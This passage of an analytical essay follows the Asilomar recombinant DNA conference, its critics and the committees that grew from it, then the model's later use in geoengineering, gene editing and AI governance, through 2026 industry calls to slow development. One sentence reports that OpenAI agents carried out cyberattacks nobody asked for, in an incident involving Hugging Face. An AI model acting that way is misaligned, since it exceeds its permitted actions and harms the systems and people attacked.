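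The organizers of Asilomar did not invite residents to take part, and many of their colleagues resisted when residents tried to. Sidney Udenfriend, a member of the RAC, predicted "brush fires" if communities helped to decide about biohazards. He feared that questions about DNA would lead to questions about everything else. *Who Decides Who Decides?* noted in 1977 that a university that gave up its exclusive right to decide on such research would probably set a precedent. When the New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, Norton Zinder and other biologists lobbied hard against it, and the governor vetoed it that summer, as Xconomy recounts. Scientists also opposed the federal bills of 1977 and 1978. King told Distillations that for years after he testified in Cambridge, colleagues he knew well walked past him without a greeting.

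Scientists did bring the public into the debate, but they were mostly not the ones who had written the Asilomar statement. Hubbard, King and the other dissenters took the argument outside the profession after failing to win it inside. This fits the critics' account better than the insiders'. But the critics also tend to assume that a broader group would have discussed broader subjects, and a forum held by the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in March 1977 complicates that assumption. The program included clergy, ethicists and a union official, and anyone could speak from the floor. Nobody excluded the larger questions, and people raised eugenics, patents and profit. Yet George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research and regretted the narrowness of the debate, observed that people turned with relief to safety because it was "a smaller and more handleable subject".

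### Outsiders on the national committees

Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, ordered the NIH to put more non-scientists on the RAC. The National Library of Medicine records that Berg and several other scientists protested, fearing that laypeople would not understand the issues. The order took effect anyway. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that 14 new members joined on December 29, 1978, and six of them were not biologists.

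The larger committee kept relaxing the rules, so the obstruction Berg feared did not happen. Its most important decision was to keep the rules compulsory. In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, a RAC member, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code and abolishing the penalties for breaking them. A working group disagreed, and its head, Susan Gottesman, offered an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money. The RAC voted for it by 17 to 3 in February 1982. Even if every outsider supported Gottesman, many of the 17 votes must have come from biologists, so the new members were not solely responsible for the result.

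The range of subjects also widened a little. Baltimore had kept weapons off the agenda in 1975, but in June 1982 the committee voted on whether to forbid the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against a ban because a 1972 treaty already covered such work. The revised guidelines may have helped the public more than the new seats did, because anyone who wanted to change the rules had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, and the committee had to discuss it in open session.

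Britain gave outsiders a more definite role on GMAG, its advisory group. The government announced the first 13 members in December 1976, and Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, lists mostly scientists and doctors, with two men from the companies Beecham and ICI. Employee representatives were to follow, and the group came to include trade union and public interest members. Its instructions already covered health monitoring and staff training, so the union members did not introduce those subjects. The government had treated the research as a workplace hazard from the beginning, which was also why it invited union members.

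The union members did gain access to company plans, and this soon caused trouble. In December 1977 GMAG decided that, for a six-month trial, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration could see particularly commercially sensitive proposals. In a question recorded in Hansard (1978), an MP accused the chairman of banning the representatives of the Trades Union Congress, the national union federation. The education secretary replied by describing the procedure. Companies would hardly have needed this protection if the union members had been there only for show. The American committee had no such dispute at that point, because private companies did not have to show it anything.

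Neither arrangement was permanent. By 1984 the British government was reconsidering GMAG, and a minister said in Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* that experts now thought the hazards "though real, are less than had been feared". In 1996 the National Institutes of Health proposed cutting the RAC from 25 members to 15 and ending its approval of individual experiments in human gene transfer. A committee called NExTRAC replaced it in 2019. NExTRAC no longer exists either, according to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Its members were presenting a plan for involving communities in research when they learned that the meeting was their last.

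### Whether this was self-regulation

Baskin and colleagues wrote in 2016, after laboratory accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a halt to funding for some virus research made it seem that scientists could not regulate themselves. They cite the early NIH guidelines as proof that scientists can. In their account, the guidelines worked because researchers cared about public health and were willing to pause exciting experiments.

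This describes the moratorium well but the guidelines less well, because a scientist who broke the guidelines could lose federal money. The arrangements of the 1970s differed in who wrote the rules, whom the rules covered and what happened to people who ignored them.

| Arrangement | Main authors of the rules | Research covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1974–75 | Eleven scientists | Whatever scientists agreed to put off | None in the United States |
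| NIH guidelines, federally funded work | Scientists, with some outside advice | NIH grants at first, then those of other agencies | Loss of funding |
| NIH guidelines, private companies | The same | Whatever companies chose to include | None |
| Cambridge law, 1977 | A citizens' board, building on the NIH guidelines | Everything in the city | Action under public health law |

Scientists had a reason to think of the second arrangement as their own. Fredrickson explains that since the Second World War the government had distributed research money largely on the judgment of other scientists, and that scientists had found their old fears of interference groundless. Although the NIH was a government agency, it did not feel like an outside one to biologists. The 1976 guidelines count as self-regulation if the term means only that the people in a field write most of the rules, but not if it also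 means that they enforce the rules on themselves. "Government regulation written mainly by scientists" is a more accurate description.

The name affects what other fields should expect to copy. Laboratories with NIH grants had to protect their funding as well as follow their conscience, so their good behavior cannot show that conscience alone was enough. The RAC's vote in 1982 suggests that most of its members did not want to test whether it was.

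Companies would have been a better test of compliance, since they had no grants to lose. Johnson reports that most of them decided to comply, but no federal agency had the authority to check. Anthony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers Union told the Academy's forum that working people laughed at the idea of containing anything with a voluntary guideline. When Senator Kennedy pressed Fredrickson, he said it was very probable that industry's precautions were as strict as the NIH's, but he agreed with Kennedy that he did not know this.

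## How Asilomar became a model for other fields and then for AI

In February 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken at the 1975 conference, organized a twenty-fifth anniversary meeting at Asilomar. Many of the original organizers attended, and they agreed that their procedure no longer suited their own field. Climate scientists and researchers in gene editing and AI have since borrowed from the procedure. In 2025 Hurlbut described the conference's reputation as "a precedent to celebrate and a model to emulate".

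Some of those who borrowed from Asilomar used its name, and often met at the same conference center. Others adopted the Asilomar model, in which experts pause their work or issue a warning, meet by invitation, and publish principles for their own field. The easiest part to borrow is the lesson that people who develop a dangerous technology can recognize the danger and hold back in time. The 1975 recommendations had force because the NIH made them conditions for its grants, a step that hardly anyone has copied.

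### Doubts at the anniversary meeting in 2000

The participants in 2000 were doubtful because they thought commercial interests had become too strong and opinions too polarized. A recent example of such commercial interests was the gene-transfer trial in which Jesse Gelsinger had died five months earlier. The scientist whose institute ran the trial had founded a company with a stake in the technology.

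In his 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg recalled that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s had worked at public institutions and could speak their minds without worrying about an employer. He expected a similar conference on a subject like embryonic stem cells to end in acrimony, because people disagreed about values. He advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because he thought it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

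His contrast with 1975 is slightly overstated, since Stanford had already applied for its patent and four of the participants came from industry. But a patent application is far from an established industry, and the advice seems sound. It also makes Asilomar harder to use as a model for AI, because companies have built nearly all the leading systems.

### Geoengineering in 2010

In March 2010 more than 150 scientists, policy specialists and others spent five days at Asilomar discussing geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming. Some proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by fertilizing the ocean with iron so that plankton absorb more of the gas. Others would reflect sunlight into space by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The organizers openly drew on the 1975 conference. They held the meeting at the same site,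 by invitation, and hoped to agree on voluntary guidelines for research.

The procedure suited this subject poorly. In 1975 biologists could begin an experiment in a secure laboratory and relax the precautions as they learned more, but climate scientists can't test the stratosphere in one. A small outdoor trial reveals little about what a full-scale program would do, and a trial large enough to reveal it would be hard to tell apart from the program. Nobody at the 2010 meeting could offer an equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria, which had let cautious and impatient biologists agree.

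In November 2010 the organizing committee published five principles. Research should serve the collective benefit, somebody should be responsible and liable for it, scientists should work openly and cooperatively, experts should assess the results repeatedly, and the public should be involved and give its consent. British academics had proposed something similar the year before. The list is broader than the 1975 statement, which did not cover public consent, but it is much less usable. Climate scientists could not use it to tell whether an experiment was acceptable, whereas biologists could look up in the 1975 statement what kind of laboratory an experiment needed.

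The critics were also quicker than in 1975. Before the meeting began, the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, and its allies objected that the participants would discuss how to experiment before the world had decided whether to experiment at all. Others questioned the sponsor, the Climate Response Fund. Its head, the oceanographer Margaret Leinen, had worked for Climos, a company that hoped to sell carbon credits for fertilizing the ocean. Cohen and Boyer's patent had raised a similar problem in 1975, but most participants at that meeting didn't know about the patent.

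The scientists at Asilomar had not sought a moratorium on geoengineering. Governments came closest to one in October 2010, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, asked countries to refrain from geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small controlled studies. The request wasn't binding, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

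### Gene editing in 2015

In January 2015, Jennifer Doudna, one of the developers of CRISPR, gathered about twenty people in Napa, California, to discuss editing human embryos. The group included Berg, Baltimore, and specialists in law and bioethics. In March, eighteen participants and colleagues published their recommendations in *Science*. They strongly discouraged any attempt to make heritable changes in patients, and they encouraged laboratory research and public discussion in the meantime. Some later accounts say that they called for a moratorium, which is stronger than what they wrote.

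The Napa meeting resembled Berg's at MIT in April 1974 more than Asilomar. Both were small gatherings of people who already shared a worry, and both produced a warning in *Science* and a request for a larger international meeting. The one requested at Napa took place in Washington in December 2015, and Baltimore chaired its organizing committee. The committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for reproduction until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the practice was appropriate. The second condition was a departure from Asilomar in 1975, when Baltimore had asked the participants to leave such questions alone.

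The gene editors had less control over their colleagues than the biologists of 1974 had. The NIH announced in April 2015 that it would not pay for the editing of human embryos, but this did not affect He Jiankui in Shenzhen, who raised his own money. A determined researcher also had less reason to hold back, since He Jiankui seems to have expected acclaim for being first. He announced the births in November 2018, just before the second international summit. His punishment came from the state rather than the profession, when a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

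The Asilomar organizers then drew opposite lessons. Baltimore continued to argue against fixed rules for a fast-moving science. In 2019, Berg and seventeen other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, under which national governments would each commit not to allow the practice for a set number of years.

### The fiftieth anniversary in 2025

About 300 people came to Asilomar in late February 2025 for a summit on the future of biotechnology. Its organizers included Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford. They wanted to use the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference to work on current problems as well as remember old ones. Participants divided into groups on dangerous pathogens and weapons, the use of AI in biology, synthetic cells, organisms meant for release, and how people imagine the future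 of biotechnology. The original conference had set aside weapons and deliberate releases.

Campos told Michigan Public that he kept hearing echoes of the original discussions. "The technologies might change," he said, but the ways people reasoned about them were "very familiar". He meant this as an observation about continuity, though critics of the original conference might take it as a complaint.

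*Spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of dangerous virus research, reports that the participants broadly agreed on red lines around biological weapons and "mirror life". Mirror life would consist of bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that natural organisms use, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. The post calls mirror life "an easy target", partly because leading researchers had already published a warning about it in *Science*. The group's own concern is gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more infectious or more harmful to study them.

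The complaint has some force. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so few people at the summit had experiments to lose, while virologists already do gain-of-function work and have built careers on it. But a red line can still be useful when few people have to give anything up. The Berg letter also concentrated on experiments that hardly anyone had done yet, and that is probably the best time to stop. Still, agreement on mirror life can't show that scientists would restrict research they already depend on.

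The summit also prompted reporters to retell the story, usually in a sentence or two. In the introduction to Greenfieldboyce (2025), *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits on genetic engineering*, an NPR host said that because nobody knew the risks, researchers "voluntarily stopped work and gathered in California". A listener would probably conclude that all the work had stopped, when researchers had stopped only two types of experiment. This is the version that most people in the AI debate are likely to have heard.

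### Katja Grace's case study

AI researchers met at Asilomar before the geoengineers did. In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society in the United States, held a small meeting there on the long-term effects of AI. The association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chose the site as a reference to the 1975 conference. This was the first AI meeting to evoke Asilomar, but its participants mainly played down the danger. Most doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, and they thought the public needed some reassurance.

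The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long considered advanced AI extremely dangerous, used the precedent more carefully. In her 2015 case study for the institute, Grace did not propose another conference. She wanted to know whether people had ever succeeded at anything like AI safety work, which skeptics considered hopelessly ambitious. To find out what made it look that way, she spoke to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and settled on six features:

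- The predicted problem is unlike earlier ones.
- Few highly regarded scientists are worried about it.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The precautions are useful only if the predicted problem is real.
- People have to act without much feedback on whether they are helping.
- They begin fifteen years or more before the event they fear.

If Asilomar had these features and still succeeded, they would be a weaker reason to give up on AI.

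Grace thought the biologists had an easier problem than AI researchers because the risks they faced were less novel. An engineered germ would be new, but gloves, quarantine and hospitals would be sensible responses to it. It also had partial precedents in mutant organisms and in species that people had moved between continents. AI risk included much less familiar possibilities, such as total unemployment or government by something that isn't human, and it was far from obvious which policies would help.

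The biologists also had better scientific support. Three of the five main organizers won Nobel Prizes, and the people who worked on recombinant DNA led the effort in 1974 and 1975. Grace noted that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk.

She found the two cases similarly complex. Both debates relied on speculative arguments that crossed several disciplines, often made by people who lacked some of the relevant expertise. She concluded that most of the precautions taken in the 1970s would have been wasted if the danger was imaginary. The exception was better laboratory habits, which Berg and the geneticist George Church both named among the conference's most important results.

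The cases differ most in the last two features. The biologists got a good deal of feedback from the risk experiments that followed the NIH guidelines. They also dealt with experiments that were months away rather than fifteen years, and left out the distant prospect of redesigning human beings. Asilomar is therefore poor evidence that scientists can respond to a remote danger, though it is fairly good evidence that they can respond to a speculative one.

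Grace counts three types of experiment in the moratorium instead of two, and puts the 1973 meeting a year and a half before the conference when the gap was two years, but neither error affects the comparison. She also examines how the decision was made, the small groups that controlled it, and motives other than public welfare. Among the factors that seem to matter to the outcome, she lists three that someone who took only the moral from Asilomar would miss: the cooperation of funding bodies, the risk of lawsuits and the threat of legislation.

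### The Asilomar AI principles of 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, held its own conference at Asilomar in January 2017. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sat on a panel about superintelligence.

The institute began by collecting proposals from earlier reports on AI and asking participants to comment on a draft list. At the conference, small groups argued over the items and rewrote them. The institute then surveyed the participants and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of them supported. Five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues.

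The 2017 principles cover weapons and ethics, which the original Asilomar conference had left out. They state that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided and that the prosperity AI creates should be shared. They also state that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled.

The participants could agree on so much because they weren't giving up anything specific. Under the 1975 statement, virologists needed better laboratories and safer organisms, and Watson voted against it. Nobody had a comparable reason to oppose a principle that AI should benefit everyone. The 90 percent rule added to the problem, since a principle that would have stopped one important group's work could hardly have passed. The institute left out the pause, the classification of experiments by risk, and any body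 that could enforce the result.

California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website still described the institute as "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles". For many people who work on AI, "Asilomar" now refers to the 2017 principles at least as often as to recombinant DNA.

### The pause letter of 2023

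In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute went from proposing principles to calling for a pause. In an open letter, it called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, it said, governments should force them to. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

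The letter quoted the 2017 Asilomar principles. But it cited human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics as evidence that society had halted dangerous technologies before, and did not mention recombinant DNA. This may have been because the 1974 moratorium ended within months and the research then flourished, which makes the moratorium an odd precedent for people who feared the technology itself.

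No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk founded his own AI company in 2023. Several signers of the Berg letter, including Cohen and Boyer, had been among the people who most wanted to do the experiments in question. But most of the well-known signers in 2023 didn't work at the laboratories that would have had to stop, and the people who did had a commercial reason to keep going.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a different reason for rejecting the idea. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time". He thought the systems of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Kourilsky had similarly objected to the recombinant DNA rules because nobody could learn the real risk without doing experiments.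 The biologists of 1974, however, used their time to plan a conference, and by the end of it they had a design for a safer phage. The 2023 signers also had a task in mind, but they had arranged no meeting and had no equivalent of the phage.

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* credits the Asilomar conference with shaping the biosafety levels that laboratories use to classify risk. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modeled on them. It required stronger safeguards for more capable systems, which is close to the central proposal of 1975, that containment should match the estimated risk. Enforcement differs, because Anthropic wrote the policy for itself and could revise it.

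### The slowdown calls of 2026

Grace's observation that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk was out of date by July 2026. That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and develop faster than people could understand or control. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Because insiders signed it, the statement is much closer to the Berg letter than the 2023 letter was, although it makes a quite different request.

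| | Berg letter, 1974 | Pause letter, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Eleven scientists in or near the field | Thousands of people, mostly outside the leading laboratories | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies |
| Who should act | Scientists everywhere | AI laboratories, or governments if they refused | The US government, with other countries |
| Request | Put off two types of experiment | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Develop the tools needed to slow AI development |
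| Duration | Until people understood the hazards better or could prevent them | At least six months | None given |

The biologists could simply stop, but the AI employees wrote that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone and had no way yet to slow down together. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to do this voluntarily before the government became involved.

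In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. The incident hurt no one, but it makes this case different from 1974, when the danger was only hypothetical.

His plan has three steps:

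1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis had all publicly agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz also says that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter.

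Amodei started his career as a biologist, but he takes the precedent for his first step from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This precedent fits his plan better than Asilomar would. The biologists took one another's word during the moratorium, whereas Amodei's plan assumes that companies will not and that outsiders have to verify what the companies do.

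### Who compared the slowdown with 1975

*Musings* (2026), Newsday's column of readers' letters, printed a letter on October 5 in which a reader asked AI companies and scientists to organize a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference. The reader described the conference's purpose as setting voluntary safety rules.

Public radio took up the lesson later that month. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, an NPR report of October 22, Fountain (2026) suggested that the geneticists could be a guide for AI leaders. The next day, *Here & Now* broadcast *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026). Neither headline names Asilomar or recombinant DNA, which suggests that the lesson is now familiar enough to be cited without them. "Gene editing" usually refers to CRISPR, but the pause that fits the description is the 1974 moratorium.

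NPR summarized the problem as "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". This could describe two different situations, and a calculation with made-up numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose an AI company assigns a value of 3 to everyone slowing down, 1 to everyone racing, and 0 to slowing down alone while the others race. Let q be the chance that the others keep a promise to slow down, and assume for simplicity that they all keep it or all break it.

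If racing ahead of rivals who have slowed is worth 2, a company that trusts the others to slow down would rather join them than cheat. If q is the probability that the others slow down, slowing down is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so the company does better by slowing down whenever q is above one half. But if racing ahead is worth 4, racing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, which is always more than 3q. In that case trust alone can never be enough, and somebody has to make racing less profitable.

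The biologists of 1974 were probably in the first situation, because a secret Type 2 experiment would have brought little credit and the field was small enough for people to hear about one another's work. The second situation is much more likely for AI companies, which can sell access to a better system without publishing how they made it. Evaluators inside each company could raise q by showing that the others are keeping their promises, but they wouldn't remove the reward for cheating. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A government could also penalize companies that broke the agreement, which makes his second step more important than the one Anthropic could take by itself.

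The critics of 1975 would also have recognized the objections of 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favored them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments. The Cambridge board is a small precedent, although it had a city council that could turn its recommendations into law.

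The motives look similar too. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first might be the AI industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". Capron gave Michigan Public much the same account of 1975, saying the lawyers had warned the scientists that if they weren't careful, people less well informed and less "solicitous to the scientists' enthusiasm for the field" would step in. People who cite Asilomar as an example of conscience should probably also mention the lawyers' warning, since a threat of outside intervention may have the same effect on AI companies.

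By the end of November 2026, Amodei had rejected the most obvious feature of the precedent, the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The biologists had no comparable worry, since colleagues in other countries joined the moratorium and nobody thought a few months' lead in cloning would decide a contest between states.

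Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If the negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as the competition with China allowed. Scientists followed the same order in 1974 and 1975, stopping first and settling the terms afterward. But Lifland's plan needs two rival governments to agree, whereas Berg needed the agreement of a few hundred colleagues who mostly knew one another.

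## Why AI debates turn to Asilomar rather than another precedent

Lifland's plan depends on an agreement between two rival governments, and the obvious precedent for that is nuclear arms control. Writers on AI often use it, perhaps more often than they use Asilomar. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Sam Altman and many AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

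### Who chooses Asilomar

Specialists in AI governance seem to treat Asilomar as one precedent among several. Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Comparisons with nuclear technology are common enough to have their own review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a set of course readings from AI Safety Fundamentals, covers nuclear arms control, environmental agreements and how armies adopted electricity.

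Company leaders prefer other precedents. Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking. He had already published a long essay on regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. A summary of it, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), describes rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would have to examine the largest models, and the government could block unsafe ones.

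People who want research funders to act can cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent, because it set aside money to study the ethics of genetics. A government or company could do the same for AI.

Asilomar is more popular with people asking what researchers themselves should do. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, titled a slide *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents the conference to general readers as a lesson in regulation. The Future of Life Institute borrowed the conference's name in 2017, and public radio and a Newsday reader cited it as an example in October 2026.

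Writers mostly choose a precedent according to who they think should act. Nuclear arms control is an example of action by governments, aviation by a regulator, the Genome Project by a funder, and Asilomar by the researchers themselves. No reliable count exists of how often writers cite each one, but Asilomar is probably the best-known example of researchers restraining themselves, and not the leading precedent for AI governance as a whole.

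### Similarity and the happy ending

One explanation is that the two situations are alike. The Berg letter and *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement of July 2026, both came from insiders worried about something that had not happened yet.

Vermeer offers a more exact test. An international system like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. The model used for genetic engineering may suit AI that is dangerous but easily accessible. On this test, a frontier system trained in an enormous data center looks more like nuclear technology, and a capable model that anyone can download looks more like recombinant DNA. Yet many people who cite Asilomar worry mainly about frontier systems.

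Early warning also can't explain why anyone would prefer Asilomar to the nuclear case, because physicists gave early warnings too. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade colleagues in several countries not to publish results that might help someone build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. Szilard's attempt resembles the AI case more than Asilomar does in one respect, because the physicists lived in countries that might soon be at war. But since it failed, nobody would cite it to encourage a voluntary pause.

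The ending is probably a large part of Asilomar's appeal. Biologists paused their experiments for seven months and nobody was hurt. Then they resumed work, won Nobel Prizes and founded an industry. That story suits people who want AI companies to be careful but also want the benefits of AI. By contrast, the nuclear proposals that historians study mostly failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* values them largely because they widen the range of policies that people are willing to imagine.

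Choosing Asilomar as a precedent because it ended well has a drawback. The biologists' good record depended heavily on the weakness of *E. coli* K-12, and AI developers can't count on similar luck. The outcome was also worse than it looked, because the Soviet Union was secretly applying the new genetics to biological weapons during the 1970s, and neither the moratorium nor the conference stopped it.

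Some people cite Asilomar in support of more than a short pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the conference as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research, pointing to the 1975 advice against cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous germs. The example is accurate, but those prohibitions were a few exceptions to a decision to resume work, whereas the treaty would close off a whole direction of research.

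The draft relies partly on scientists' consciences, but it also cites American export controls that restricted encryption until 1996, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and Project Overcast, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. It concludes from Overcast that a state can influence researchers by paying them well. These are better precedents for a treaty that some researchers would oppose, but they are much less attractive.

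### A good part for developers

Asilomar also makes developers look good. In the usual version, the scientists doing the research notice the danger, stop, and write the rules. In the nuclear story, scientists build the weapon and then lose control of it to governments, and in the banking story, the government sends supervisors because it doesn't want to trust what the bankers tell it.

This probably helped in 2017, when people from AI companies attended the conference and supported its principles, but it explains less about 2026. Amodei has as much reason as anyone to want a flattering precedent, but he chose banks and airlines, two closely supervised industries. The people who brought up Asilomar included radio journalists and a newspaper reader, who had no AI company to defend. The draft treaty also cites Asilomar and would put many developers out of their current work.

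### A procedure that is easy to copy

I think the best explanation for why people keep trying to repeat Asilomar, and not just write about it, is that a conference is easier to organize than an arms control treaty. A treaty takes years and requires governments, but a professor or a small nonprofit can organize a conference, which requires a guest list, a few days and a closing statement.

People debating AI also keep returning to Asilomar itself. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the conference center there to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Nuclear weapons have their own long history, yet the experts discussed them at a site known for a meeting on recombinant DNA. The location alone is weak evidence that the precedent drew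 them there, because Asilomar is also a pleasant conference center within driving distance of Silicon Valley.

People can also invoke Asilomar without explaining what they are proposing. In the slide, Crowcroft compares AI to recombinant DNA and writes that "this stuff is too dangerous to let loose", but doesn't explain what an Asilomar conference for AI would do. The slide's other remedies are more research on "HCAI", presumably human-centered AI, and the more extreme Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

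A conference is also a good way to get people to act together when their reasons differ. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) hoped to get people worried about present uses of AI to cooperate with people worried about much more advanced systems. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical step and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. The 1975 vote fits this description fairly well, since cautious and impatient biologists had different reasons to support using weakened bacteria.

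Stix and Maas use Asilomar as one of three historical cases, two of them successes. The other success is the work of scientists who helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. The failure is nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left outsiders with a caricature of the field. For Stix and Maas's purpose, it matters most that the scientists at Asilomar stayed together, and less whether they discussed the right question.

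### Which histories AI writers cite

The insiders' version may also be popular because it is the one people find first. If so, papers on AI should cite Berg and his colleagues more often than Krimsky, Wright or Hurlbut. Four works allow a rough check:

- Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, relies on Berg's 2008 essay in *Nature* for its passage on Asilomar. Abiri, a law professor, argues that countries do not become safer by dropping AI rules in order to win a race.
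- Stix and Maas cite the 1975 summary statement, Grace's case study, and Berg and Singer's anniversary article.
- *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which discusses whether people should take the risks of advanced AI seriously, draws on Grace.
- Blue and Hogan cite Berg, Grace, and Berg and Singer, but also Krimsky, Gottweis, Hurlbut and Parthasarathy.

Only Blue and Hogan, who set out to criticize the Asilomar model, cite the critical histories for their account of the conference. This is what we would expect if insider accounts reach more readers, but four works are a very small sample, and not a random one. Grace's study also complicates the count because she was not at the conference. It relies partly on interviews with Berg and Baltimore, but it also includes some of the critics' concerns.

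A source's length may affect whether people cite it as much as their opinion of the scientists does. Berg's essay is two pages long, Berg and Singer's article three and the summary statement four, while Wright's book has nearly 600 pages. A law professor who needs only a sentence or two about Asilomar has a practical reason to cite Berg's essay. People who already want a success story may also look for a source that tells one, in which case their opinion was not formed by the source they cite.

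Some of the mistakes in these papers don't come from the insiders. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* makes the common mistake of saying that the conference called for the moratorium. Stix and Maas write that the ethics of reshaping life helped bring the biologists together at Asilomar, which gives the organizers more credit than they gave themselves. In condensing the history to a sentence, the papers apparently left out even the limits that the participants admitted.

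The citations are therefore consistent with the idea that insider accounts have shaped the AI debate, but they don't show that these accounts made Asilomar popular. Asilomar's easily copied procedure and happy ending explain more of its popularity.

### Whether the AI principles served the industry

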